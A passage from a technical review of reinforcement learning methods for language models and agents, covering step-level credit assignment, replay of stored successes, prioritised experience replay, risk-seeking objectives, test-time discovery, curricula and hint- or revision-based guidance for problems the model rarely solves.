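Uniform credit is even cruder for agents, whose rollouts can run to 100 turns or more. Sampling fresh continuations is also harder, because the program has to restore the environment as well as the text to its earlier state. GiGPO avoids this by using the rollouts already in the group. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), GiGPO compares what happened after different actions taken from the same state, which only works if rollouts pass through the same states.

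Hindsight credit starts from the known outcome and looks back. It weights an action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\rho=\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

where $h$ is the probability of the action among those rollouts from $s$ that go on to succeed. The second equality is Bayes' rule, and it means that $\rho$ is the factor by which the action raised the chance of success. In the toy case, $\rho$ is 10 for each decisive token and 1 for the rest.

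$h$ is hard to estimate from very few successes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by putting the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measuring the probability the model then gives each action it took, relative to the average action in that rollout. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). The estimate still relies only on the model's own predictions of which actions fit the outcome, and nothing in the environment confirms them.

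### TrajEvolve: deleting steps to see which ones mattered

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces that opinion with an experiment that tests only whether each step of a success was necessary. The program deletes a step, along with any later steps that become impossible without it, and runs the remaining actions again. If the task still succeeds, the step was redundant and stays deleted for the later tests; otherwise, it counts as necessary.

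In one example, an agent takes ten steps to put a clean knife on a side table. The first four, in which it visits and opens two drawers, turn out to be redundant. In the other six, it goes to the countertop, picks up the knife, and then goes to the sink and the side table. GRPO would give all ten steps the same credit.

The labels affect training in three ways:

- A success loses reward in proportion to its share of redundant steps, and each necessary step gets a bonus.
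- A 1.5-billion-parameter model learns from the labels to judge steps in failed rollouts, where deletion can't help. It starts with labels from about 2,000 successes that a 14-billion-parameter model generated.
- Every five iterations, the program edits some earlier rollouts and trains on the edited versions that succeed. It cuts redundant steps, corrects invalid actions, or goes back to just before the first error and lets the model try again.

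| Success rate | GRPO | GiGPO | TrajEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B model | 78.1% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| ALFWorld, 7B model | 87.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| WebShop, 1.5B model | 58.3% | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| WebShop, 7B model | 65.9% | 68.8% | 82.0% |

Better credit explains only part of these large gains. Removing the edited rollouts hurt performance more than removing the step-level credit. The table compares methods after equal numbers of iterations, but each training step took about 1.5 times as long as with GRPO. Comparing results across papers is even riskier. For the same 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GRPO scores 77.6% in Tan and colleagues' paper and 87.5% here, a larger gap than TrajEvolve's lead over GRPO.

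The method needs an environment that responds the same way when the program repeats the same actions. It can also wrongly count searching as unnecessary. The agent opened the drawers to look for the knife, and it could have skipped them only if it had already known where the knife was. Deleting an action tests whether the task can be completed without it, not whether the agent needed the information it provided. Wen and colleagues automatically keep actions that only gather information, such as examining an object, but this exemption doesn't cover opening a drawer because that changes the environment. Penalising such steps could discourage useful searching, although the success rates on ALFWorld show no sign of harm.

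### Why finer credit still needs a success

If every continuation from every point fails, all the estimated values are zero, and so are the differences between them. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, say this is why VinePPO learned nothing on a task their model never solved. When every rollout in a group fails, continuations can provide a learning signal only if at least one of them succeeds, as one might if it started from a failed rollout that got two of the three decisive tokens right. Tan and colleagues' hindsight weight multiplies the final reward, so it also assigns no credit when that reward is zero, and the deletion test can't be applied without a successful output.

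A process reward model can still score the steps of a failed rollout, and so can the step judge in TrajEvolve. Both get their signal from outside the current rollouts, from human labels or from successes that some model produced earlier.

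## What replaying a stored success can do

Replaying a success lets the language model learn from it even at steps where all the fresh rollouts fail. The time this could save depends on the success rate, and a model with one parameter is enough to work out how.

### Three updates in a one-parameter model

Call the number θ, and let it set the success rate through the sigmoid function:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

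At θ = −6.9 the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and at θ = 0 it succeeds half the time. There is only one way to succeed and one way to fail. Three updates can move θ from the first value to the second:

- The plain policy gradient climbs the average reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 the average reward is $p$, and its slope is $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)$.
- The second update divides that slope by the standard deviation of the reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as GRPO does. This leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.
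- The third stores one success and raises its log-probability at every step, with no correction for how rarely the model would write it. The slope of $\ln p$ is $1-p$.

If θ moves at speed $v(\theta)$, the climb takes

$$T=\int_{\theta_0}^{0}\frac{d\theta}{v(\theta)}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting value. The integrals are simplest in terms of the starting odds against success, $a=(1-p_0)/p_0$, which are 999 to 1 when the starting success rate $p_0$ is 0.001.

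| Update | Speed of θ | Exact time to p = 0.5 | Approximately | Time to 1% | Time to 10% | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | $p(1-p)$ | $a+2\ln a-1/a$ | $1/p_0$ | 905 | 1,000 | 1,013 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $2(\sqrt a-1/\sqrt a)$ | $2/\sqrt{p_0}$ | 43 | 58 | 63 |
| One stored success, uncorrected | $1-p$ | $\ln a+1-1/a$ | $\ln(1/p_0)+1$ | 2.3 | 4.8 | 7.9 |

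A unit of time is the number of updates in which a constant push of 1 moves θ by 1, so only the ratios between the rows matter. With the plain gradient, nearly 90% of the time goes to getting from 0.1% to 1%, because a success can push θ only as often as it occurs. Replay pushes hardest at the start, when the success is rarest. If the starting rate were one in a million, the three times would be about 1,000,000, 2,000 and 15.

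These idealised figures assume tiny steps, the same learning rate for all three updates, and exact averages instead of samples. The last assumption makes the second update look faster than it would be in practice, because a real group of 16 usually contains no success and so has a standard deviation of zero. For groups of size G, the average push from GRPO's formula equals the average standard deviation within a group. While successes are rare, this is about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, which for G = 16 is only 3.9 times the plain gradient. The climb then takes about 270 units instead of 63. Getting close to 63 would require groups large enough to contain several successes, which means thousands of rollouts per problem.

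The third update has a different limitation because it needs a success to store. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 rollouts on average to find its first success, and replay doesn't reduce that number.

Replaying a stored success is also biased, because it increases $\ln p$ when the goal is to increase the success rate $p$. With one problem and one way to succeed, the bias is harmless because both are highest at $p=1$. With several problems, the two objectives can favor different updates. Raising one problem's success rate from 0.001 to 0.002 adds as much to $\ln p$ as raising another's from 0.5 to 1, although the second change adds 500 times as much to the average reward. Multiplying the update by $p$, to give the stored success its proper weight in the average reward, would remove the bias but make the first update slow again.

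A real model can also succeed in many ways, while replay raises the probability of one particular text, including its incidental wording. The 8 units are therefore best read as the most that replay could achieve, because this figure applies when the success has already been found and every update helps.

### Prioritised experience replay

Replay is much older than language models. The best-known method for choosing what to replay comes from *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015), which applied it to agents that learn Atari games from the screen. The method built on DQN (Deep Q-Network), an agent that stores its last million transitions. Each transition records a single move as the state before it, the action, the reward and the state after it. DQN sampled transitions uniformly at random and used each one about eight times.

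DQN learns values instead of a policy. Its network $Q(S,A)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $A$ in state $S$, with later rewards counting for less. After a move that earns reward $R$ and leads to state $S'$, the agent can compare that estimate with a better-informed one:

$$\delta=R+\gamma\max_a Q(S',a)-Q(S,A)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The difference $\delta$, called the temporal-difference error, measures how far the result of the move was from the agent's prediction. Schaul and colleagues used the size of this error as the priority, reasoning that the agent can learn most from the moves it predicted worst.

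The program draws transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is a priority, not a success rate. One version sets it to $|\delta_i|$ plus a small constant, so that no transition has zero priority. Another sorts the store by $|\delta|$ and uses 1/rank, which makes sampling insensitive to a few very large errors. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly priority affects sampling. At $\alpha=0$, every transition is equally likely. With three transitions of priority 8, 1 and 1, the first gets 80% of the draws at $\alpha=1$ and 64% at $\alpha=0.6$, the value Schaul and colleagues chose for the first version.

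Always replaying the most surprising transition, the one with the largest error, would be simpler but causes three problems. The program updates a transition's error only when it replays it, so a transition with a small error at first might never be replayed. Random rewards produce large errors that learning can't remove. The agent would also train on a small, repetitive set of transitions and overfit to it. New transitions enter the buffer with the highest priority so far, so the agent will probably learn from each of them at least once.

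Drawing unevenly changes the average that the agent learns from. A correcting weight on each update compensates:

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

$N$ is the number of stored transitions, and the program divides all the weights by the largest one so that they never enlarge an update. The correction ranges from none at $\beta=0$ to complete at $\beta=1$. Schaul and colleagues raised $\beta$ steadily from 0.4 to 1 over training because they expected bias to matter most near the end. In the example with three transitions and $\alpha=0.6$, the surprising one would have a weight of 0.61 at the start of training and 0.29 at the end, while the other two would have a weight of 1 throughout.

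Prioritising is still useful when full correction restores the average, because the agent takes many small steps on a surprising transition instead of a few large ones, and small steps are safer in a neural network. On a few games, full correction from the start slowed early learning compared with no correction, but it lowered the risk of settling too soon on a poor strategy and sometimes gave a better final score.

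#### Blind Cliffwalk

Schaul and colleagues built a small environment called Blind Cliffwalk to isolate the effect of rare success. The agent must pass through $n$ states in a row, choosing between two actions in each. One action moves it forward and the other ends the attempt. The correct action alternates from state to state, so learning it in one state doesn't help in the next. The only reward is a 1 after the last state, and an agent acting at random reaches it with probability $2^{-n}$.

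The buffer held the transitions from running all $2^n$ possible action sequences in an environment with $n$ states, where exactly one sequence succeeds. With 16 states, that makes 65,536 sequences and 131,070 transitions, only one of which carries a reward. Uniform replay draws that transition about once in 131,000 tries, and replaying it teaches the agent the value of only the final state. Because the value estimates update backwards one state at a time, the agent next needs to replay the move into that state, and then the move before it.

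Prioritising by surprise follows this path almost automatically, because the rewarded move is surprising until the agent has learned it, and learning it makes the previous move surprising. In the larger versions, prioritised replay needed orders of magnitude fewer updates than uniform replay. The possible speed-up grows exponentially with $n$, as measured with an idealised chooser that always picked the transition that would most reduce the agent's total error. Both results start with the success already in the store. How long a real agent would take to find it by chance is a separate question, as it was in the one-parameter model.

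#### The Atari result

Adding prioritised replay to DQN improved the score on 41 of 49 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human expert 100%, the median score rose from 48% to 106%. The gain was smaller over Double DQN, a stronger baseline, where the median across 57 games rose from 111% to 128% with priorities proportional to error and to 113% with priorities by rank. Prioritised agents matched Double DQN's final performance in a little under half the training time. Most of these scores come from a single training run per game. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (Fujita, 2025) later introduced a refinement that prevents some transitions from being drawn by chance far more often than their priority warrants, which brought modest further gains.

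Prioritising did not lead to success in every game with rare rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must complete a long series of moves to earn any reward, every version scored between 0% and 1%.

Replay as used in DQN carries over to language models only in part. DQN is based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions, and transitions from an old version of the agent can help with that. Policy gradient methods instead estimate how to change the current policy, and old data can bias that estimate. GRPO also has no value network whose prediction errors could set replay priorities, so replay for language models needs another way to choose which samples to reuse.

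### Replaying good outputs to a policy

Three methods from 2018 replayed good outputs directly to a policy. All three trained small networks from scratch on games or short programs, where the initial success rate can be far lower than a pretrained language model's. They differ mainly in how strongly they reinforce a stored success and when they stop reinforcing it.

#### Self-imitation learning

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, had an agent copy its own past decisions, but only the ones that turned out better than it now expects. The agent has a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a value network $V_\theta(s)$ that predicts the total reward from state $s$. For a stored decision $a$ in state $s$ that led to a total reward of $R$, the policy minimises

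$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(R-V_\theta(s)\big)_+$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. If the past reward beats the prediction, the agent makes the decision more likely, in proportion to the difference. If not, the decision has no effect. The same difference serves as the priority for drawing from the buffer. A similar term raises $V_\theta(s)$ towards $R$, so the push fades as the agent comes to expect the success.

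This rule has no importance ratio, so it closely resembles the third update in the one-parameter model. With $R=1$ and a value estimate equal to the true success rate, θ moves at $(1-p)^2$ and takes 9.4 units to reach $p=0.5$, compared with 7.9 for replay at full strength, so the fading push adds only 1.5 units. Oh and colleagues justify copying without a correction on the grounds that, in a deterministic environment, a total reward the agent has once achieved is a lower bound on what it could achieve again.

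*Self-Imitation Learning* uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its main illustration. The agent has to pick up a key before it can open a door, and both actions earn a reward. The baseline, a standard method called A2C, often picked up the key by chance but never learned to do it reliably. With self-imitation, the agent quickly learned to fetch the key, which let it explore further and discover the door. The final score rose from 6 to 1,100. Across 49 Atari games, self-imitation improved on the baseline in 35 and raised the median score from 96.1% to 138.7% of human level.

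Replay also can't help until the agent has succeeded at least once. On the game Venture, the agent never earned a reward during training, so it had nothing to copy and finished with a score of zero. A competing method that gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states scored 1,400.

Copying early successes can also keep an agent from finding better solutions. Oh and colleagues built a small grid world with a key, a door, a treasure and two apples near the start, and many agents learned to collect only the apples. Agents trained with self-imitation consistently found the full solution only when they also received an exploration bonus. In the game Star Gunner, self-imitation lowered the score from about 57,400 to 31,300. Reducing the amount of self-imitation later in training fixed such cases.

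In simulated robot tasks, self-imitation helped PPO more when Oh and colleagues delayed the reward, delivering it only every 20 steps. When they kept the same replay priorities but switched to an existing update rule with importance ratios, the Atari median fell to 46.8%, well below the baseline without replay. They suspect the ratios caused the drop, because these weaken the update from a past success that the current policy is unlikely to repeat. The two rules also differ in other ways, so the experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

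#### Memory-augmented policy optimisation

*Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) presents a method, MAPO, that aims to keep the benefits of replay without its bias. The model reads a question about a table, such as where an athlete's last first-place finish occurred, and writes a short program to find the answer. The reward is 1 if the program returns the right answer and 0 otherwise. For each question, a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ stores the programs that have earned a reward of 1 so far.

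The method splits the average reward into a part inside the buffer and a part outside it:

$$J(\theta)=\pi_{\mathcal B}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{inside}}[R]+(1-\pi_{\mathcal B})\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}[R],\qquad \pi_{\mathcal B}=\sum_{a\in\mathcal B}\pi_\theta(a)$$

The weight $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ is the total probability the current model gives to the stored programs. The algorithm can compute the part inside the buffer exactly, by going through every stored program, or estimate it by sampling from the buffer. It estimates the part outside the buffer from fresh samples, discarding any that are already stored. The objective is unchanged, so the gradient estimate is unbiased, and it is less noisy because the model doesn't have to find the known successes again by chance.

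Unbiased also means slow. In the one-parameter model $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ is just $p$, and the method moves θ at exactly the speed of the plain policy gradient. Liang and colleagues describe this as a cold start: a poor policy gives its best programs so little probability that the gradient all but ignores them. Their remedy is to raise the weight to at least some minimum α:

$$\pi^{c}_{\mathcal B}=\max(\pi_{\mathcal B},\alpha)$$

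This α is unrelated to the exponent in prioritised replay. While the model rarely writes the stored programs, the minimum applies and biases the gradient towards them. Once their total probability passes α, the minimum no longer applies and the bias disappears by itself. A minimum of 0.1 would cut the climb in the one-parameter model from 1,013 units to roughly 60.

On WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, MAPO answered 42.3% of the development questions correctly. The plain policy gradient stayed below 10%, and so did MAPO without the minimum weight, so an unbiased buffer alone was not enough. MAPO also stayed below 10% without its systematic search for new programs, which never tries the same program twice and had generated 50,000 programs per question before training began. Much of the result therefore depends on finding successes, and the buffer then ensures that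 they affect training.

The same experiments show roughly how much the bias of the third update lowers accuracy. A version that raised the likelihood of all the best stored programs equally reached 36.8%, 5.5 points below MAPO, which draws stored programs in proportion to their current probability. Some stored programs get the right answer for the wrong reason, such as computing 2 + 2 to answer "what is two times two", and the equal version reinforces them as much as the sound ones. On WikiSQL, a larger set with simpler questions, the gap was only 2.1 points (70.1% against 72.2%).

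#### Priority queue training

Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, used replay in almost pure form. A small network writes programs in a language with only eight commands. A queue keeps the 10 best distinct programs found so far, and training maximises their average log-probability:

$$O(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde a_k)$$

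Here $\tilde a_k$ is the $k$-th program in the queue and $K$ is 10. The network then samples new programs. Any program that scores higher than the worst one in the queue replaces it, and the cycle repeats. The method uses no policy gradient, baseline or importance ratio, though a small entropy bonus keeps the samples varied. Abolafia and colleagues settled on 10 because the network memorised a very small queue too easily, while a large one diluted the training data with poor programs.

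Priority queue training was tested on 26 coding tasks, such as reversing a list or adding two numbers, with 25 runs per task and up to 20 million programs per run. It found a program that passed the test cases in an average of 13.0 of the 25 runs, compared with 3.3 for the plain policy gradient and 8.6 for a genetic algorithm. Combining the queue with the policy gradient barely changed the average, which was 12.9.

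The reward gave partial credit for outputs close to the right one, so the queue could fill with progressively better programs before any of them fully worked. Abolafia and colleagues note that random search could already find programs with some reward, which let the process start from an empty queue. Under a strict pass-or-fail reward, the queue would have had nothing to rank until the first full solution. Many of the successful programs overfit the test cases. On additional cases, the queue's average fell from 13.0 successful runs to 5.7, still above the genetic algorithm (4.3) and the policy gradient (1.5).

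### Searches that need one excellent answer

Priority queue training kept only the best program from each run, and the quality of the network's average program didn't matter. Replay can therefore be used to find a single good output as well as to train a general model. Overcommitting to one stored output harms a general model, which has to do well on new problems, but it matters less to someone looking for a faster program or a tighter mathematical bound, who can discard the model afterwards.

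#### Risk-seeking policy gradients

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a network to find the formula behind a set of data points. They noted that the policy gradient improves the average formula when only the best one matters. Their alternative maximises the average reward among the top fraction ε of outputs:

$$J_{\text{risk}}(\theta;\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid R\ge R_\varepsilon(\theta)\big]$$

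The threshold $R_\varepsilon$ is the reward that only a fraction ε of outputs reach. In a batch of $N$ outputs $\tau_i$ with rewards $R_i$, the gradient estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\ge \tilde R_\varepsilon}\big(R_i-\tilde R_\varepsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where $\tilde R_\varepsilon$ is the threshold measured on the batch. The program discards every output below the threshold, and the threshold itself serves as the baseline. With ε at 5%, a batch of 1,000 formulas would contribute about 50, weighted by how far each one exceeds the weakest of them.

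The risk-seeking gradient selects its best formulas for training but uses each in only one update, and the program keeps only the best formula overall, as the final answer. In a direct comparison on 12 standard formulas, with 100 runs for each, it still did better than replay. It recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 75.2% for priority queue training, the replay method, and 46.7% for the plain policy gradient. All three versions used the same network and differed only in the training objective. The risk-seeking version's largest lead over the queue was on √x, which it recovered in 96% of runs and the queue in 21%. On most of the other formulas the two were close, and the queue did better on a few.

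Petersen and colleagues also tracked rewards during training on √x. The plain policy gradient ended with a higher average reward, while the risk-seeking version ended with better top outputs and a better best formula, as expected from their objectives. When they added random noise to the reward on another formula, the risk-seeking version remained stable, but the queue's results came to depend on luck, because a queue never re-scores its contents and a mediocre formula with one lucky score can stay in it.

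The risk-seeking gradient is much less useful with pass-or-fail rewards. While the success rate is below ε, it equals the plain gradient multiplied by 1/ε. This speed-up is fixed, so replay becomes faster once successes are rare enough. Once more than a fraction ε of the batch succeeds, the threshold equals 1, no output exceeds it, and learning stops.

#### Discovery at test time

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) applied the same idea to a large language model. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains the open model gpt-oss-120b on a single problem to find one record-breaking solution. A run has 50 steps of 512 rollouts and costs about $500. Rewards are continuous, such as the inverse of a program's running time.

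The objective gives most weight to the best rollouts without setting a hard threshold. For a group that starts from the same point $s$, it is

$$J_\beta(\theta;s)=\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big],\qquad A(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]}-1$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage of rollout $a$, before a penalty for moving away from the original model. A β near zero gives an objective close to the average reward, and a very large one counts only the maximum. A fixed β is hard to choose, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one leaves almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements are tiny. The program therefore sets β separately for each group, so that the reweighted group differs from an evenly weighted one by a fixed amount, a KL divergence of ln 2. Spreading all the weight evenly over half of the group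 would use up exactly that amount. If one rollout in a group of 64 stands out and the rest tie, it gets about 31% of the total weight, which is 20 times an even share. It gets this weight whether it is far better than the others or only slightly better.

TTT-Discover also stores its solutions, but it reuses them in the prompt. At each step, the program picks eight starting points from the buffer and prompts the model to improve on each. The model generates 64 rollouts per starting point, then trains on these new rollouts once. A good solution can therefore influence the search for the rest of the run, while every training batch is on-policy.

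To pick the starting points, the program scores each stored solution $s$ by

$$Q(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from $s$ has earned, or the reward of $s$ itself if there have been none. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer, $n(s)$ counts how often the program has already built on $s$ or its descendants, $T$ is the total number of such expansions, and $c$ sets how much to explore. The formula adapts one from game-playing programs, which normally use the average result for $Q$. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the maximum because they want starting points that lead to one excellent solution, even if they also lead to many bad ones. The second term shrinks as a starting point is reused, which keeps the search from returning to the same one indefinitely.

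One experiment separated the effects of training and reuse on a single task, which was to write a fast GPU program for an operation called TriMul. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Choice of starting point | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive β | Scoring formula | 1,203 |
| Fixed β | Scoring formula | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Scoring formula | 1,986 |
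| No training | Scoring formula | 2,061 |
| Adaptive β | Usually the best so far, sometimes random | 1,329 |
| Adaptive β | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Training barely helped when every attempt started from scratch. Reuse without training cut the time by more than half, and adding training with the adaptive objective cut it by a further 42%. Training for the average reward added very little, even with reuse. The comparison covers one task and reports one best program for each version, so small differences such as 1,203 against 1,329 could be due to chance.

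At the time, the method set records on several problems. It lowered the best known upper bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about splitting whole numbers into two sets, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Sampling 25,600 solutions from the untrained model also beat the old record, with 0.380906, so training and reuse account for only part of the improvement. Training and reuse mattered far more for TriMul, but on a second GPU task the method did not beat the best human entries. In later work, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest changes while a larger frozen model writes the solutions, and *CURIO* (2026) adds an exploration signal based on prediction errors.

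TTT-Discover needs continuous rewards, which most of the problems in earlier sections lack. If all 64 rollouts in a group fail a pass-or-fail test, every advantage is zero before the penalty, as in GRPO. The buffer doesn't help either, because its failed solutions all have the same reward, which gives the program no basis for choosing one to build on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list sparse and pass-or-fail rewards among the most important unsolved problems.

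## Choosing a remedy from the measured success rate

Replay needs a success to store, so the right remedy depends on whether the run is likely to find one. If a run will give a prompt $n$ rollouts in total, over all its visits, it should produce about $np$ successes. Together with $Gp$, the expected number of successes in one group, this sorts prompts into three ranges:

- If $np$ is well below 1, the run will probably never solve the prompt, and something other than replay has to produce a success first.
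- If $np$ is above 1 but $Gp$ is well below 1, the run will find a few successes with many all-fail groups in between. Replay has the most to offer here.
- If $Gp$ is about 1 or more, most groups are mixed and ordinary training works.

With groups of 8 and 20 visits per prompt, $n$ is 160 and the boundaries fall at success rates of about 0.6% and 12.5%. They vary between runs: R1-Zero's training used at most 32 rollouts per question, in groups of 16, which puts them at about 3% and 6%. The boundaries are also based on the average number of successes per prompt, so prompts below the lower one can still succeed. If $np$ is 0.3, about a quarter of such prompts will produce a success, and it is worth storing.

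Estimating $p$ takes the least compute when you use the success counts already in the training log, pooled over several recent visits to each problem. Measuring $p$ separately can take more compute than the training. Cai and colleagues sort problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first success, using up to 256 attempts with each of three random seeds. For 10,000 problems, that could take more than seven million rollouts.

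### When the model never succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh studied cases where the model never succeeds, using a task whose difficulty they could set exactly. The model gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and has to write out the path from the centre to the tip of a given branch. With 10 branches of 10 nodes each, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never earned a reward during training.

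They tried four methods, and all of them ended with a success rate of zero. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation and VinePPO both had nothing to learn from. The other two are more instructive:

- "Progress rewards" give each step credit for raising the success rate of a second model, the prover. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the problems. At least half of the step credits were then non-zero, but the model still never solved the task, and its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training.
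- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for succeeding at least once in N attempts, which should encourage variety. When almost every attempt fails, its formula gives the failures very large negative weights. On a smaller graph, these weights also drove the model into repeating characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this, but the model still learned nothing.

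All four methods learned a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. The implementations therefore worked, at least when the model already succeeded some of the time.

Changing the training data solved the problem. When half of the prompts used graphs with five branches of five nodes, the same plain algorithm also learned the large graphs. The 65% prover had trained only on the five-by-five graphs, which shows how strong this transfer was.

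But some easy problems didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of two nodes, it could look the answer up in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the problems. Mixing all four sizes in equal parts did work, so there was no need to know the right difficulty in advance.

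This agrees with the *POPE* experiments, where a closely related easy problem helped slightly and an unrelated one interfered. A curriculum beats more sampling when the easier problems train the skills that the hard ones require. Such problems were easy to find here, since a small star graph poses the same task as a large one, but they are harder to find in mathematics or software. The recipe also requires a model that can already solve at least some problems.

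Cai and colleagues applied a curriculum to competition maths. If most problems are still unsolved after 256 attempts, they train on a broad range of difficulty so that enough groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. They drop the easy problems only once the model has mastered them. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five starting models, while standard training lowered it by 0.5. Each round also included a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the curriculum.

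### When guidance beats more sampling

If there are no suitable easier problems, the training program can help the model with the hard one. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, work out when this finds successes faster than extra attempts. Suppose the program generates $K$ unaided rollouts with success rate $p$ and $K_g$ guided ones with success rate $s$. The chance of at least one success is

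$$P_{\text{guided}}=1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}$$

while the same number of unaided rollouts gives

$$P_{\text{plain}}=1-(1-p)^{K+K_g}$$

Guidance is more likely than plain sampling to find a success exactly when $s>p$. With four rollouts of each kind, $p$ = 0.1% and $s$ = 10%, guidance finds a success 35% of the time and plain sampling 0.8%.

This standard is easy to meet. The comparison leaves out the resources needed to produce the guidance, and a guided success is useful only if the model later succeeds without help.

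#### Hints

In Liao and colleagues' method, SAGE, the model reads a reference solution and writes a short plan to use as a hint. SAGE adds a hint to the prompt only after every attempt in a group has failed, and tries up to three levels of detail until an attempt succeeds. The best hint brings the success rate close to one half, so a hint can be too strong as well as too weak.

The right hint therefore changes as the model improves. On Liao and colleagues' 4,500 never-solved prompts, fresh hints from the current model worked better than fixed hints or hints from a stronger model.

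With a 3-billion-parameter model, SAGE reduced the share of training prompts that never produced a success from 40.2% to 30.0%, and raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from GRPO's 21.9% to 23.9%. But on a 7-billion-parameter model, SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO and gained 1.2 points. A lighter version, which sets the hint level from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long and gained 0.8 points. GRPO didn't get the extra time, so these results don't show whether hints work better than using that time for more rollouts.

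#### Guided revision

Phan and colleagues' method, RGPO, shows the model part of the reference solution. If every attempt at a problem fails during one pass through the data, the program reveals one more segment of the solution on the next pass, and it hides a segment again after a pass with a success. The model sees this partial solution and feedback on its earlier attempts, then writes a complete new solution. The program keeps the new solution only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt, and then trains the model to produce it from the original prompt.

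In a simulation, each hard problem required four difficult decisions, and the reference solutions were wrong about three of the eight kinds of decision. GRPO solved none of the hard test problems, while RGPO solved 99.5%. Training directly on the flawed solutions reached 12.8%, as did RGPO without its check on the score. RGPO accepted an average of 7.4 guided solutions per run. So few were enough because the same decisions came up in many problems, which is an important condition for similar results elsewhere.

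Always showing the full solution failed in both the simulation and a real run. The model learned to copy the answer, so it earned a high training reward but did poorly once the solution was removed. With adaptive guidance, a 3-billion-parameter language model averaged 26.8% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO.

Unlike RGPO, Liao and colleagues keep the hint in the prompt during the update. They found that removing it lowered average accuracy from 59.2% to 56.5%. RGPO removes the hint because Phan and colleagues expect a model trained with hints to depend on them. The two results are compatible, since Liao and colleagues' test removed the hint for all rollouts, including the failures, while RGPO trains only on verified successes. Removing the hint seems safer when the failures are filtered out.

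#### Revising failed outputs

*LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between repairing failures and extra sampling. It trained a model on maths problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts, and either doubled the group size or repaired some of the failures.

A language model reads each token as a list of numbers. LatentRevise adjusts these numbers for the first 80% of a failed output, in ten small steps that make the known correct answer more likely and the original ending less likely. The model then writes a new ending. If the new answer is correct, LatentRevise converts the adjusted numbers back to the nearest real tokens and adds the repaired output to the group. The method produced at least one success on about 40% of the problems.

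| Training of a 1.5B model on never-solved problems | Time | Average pass@1 | Average pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 16.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 5.8 hours | 14.7% | 44.8% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 9.6 hours | 17.7% | 50.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, with revision | 7.2 hours | 18.1% | 53.5% |

Revision did slightly better than doubling the group size and took 25% less time. More sampling still accounted for most of the improvement in pass@1, even on problems chosen because the model had never solved them. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern for pass@1, but its pass@32 fell from 64.4% to 58.9% with the larger groups and rose to 65.1% with revision.

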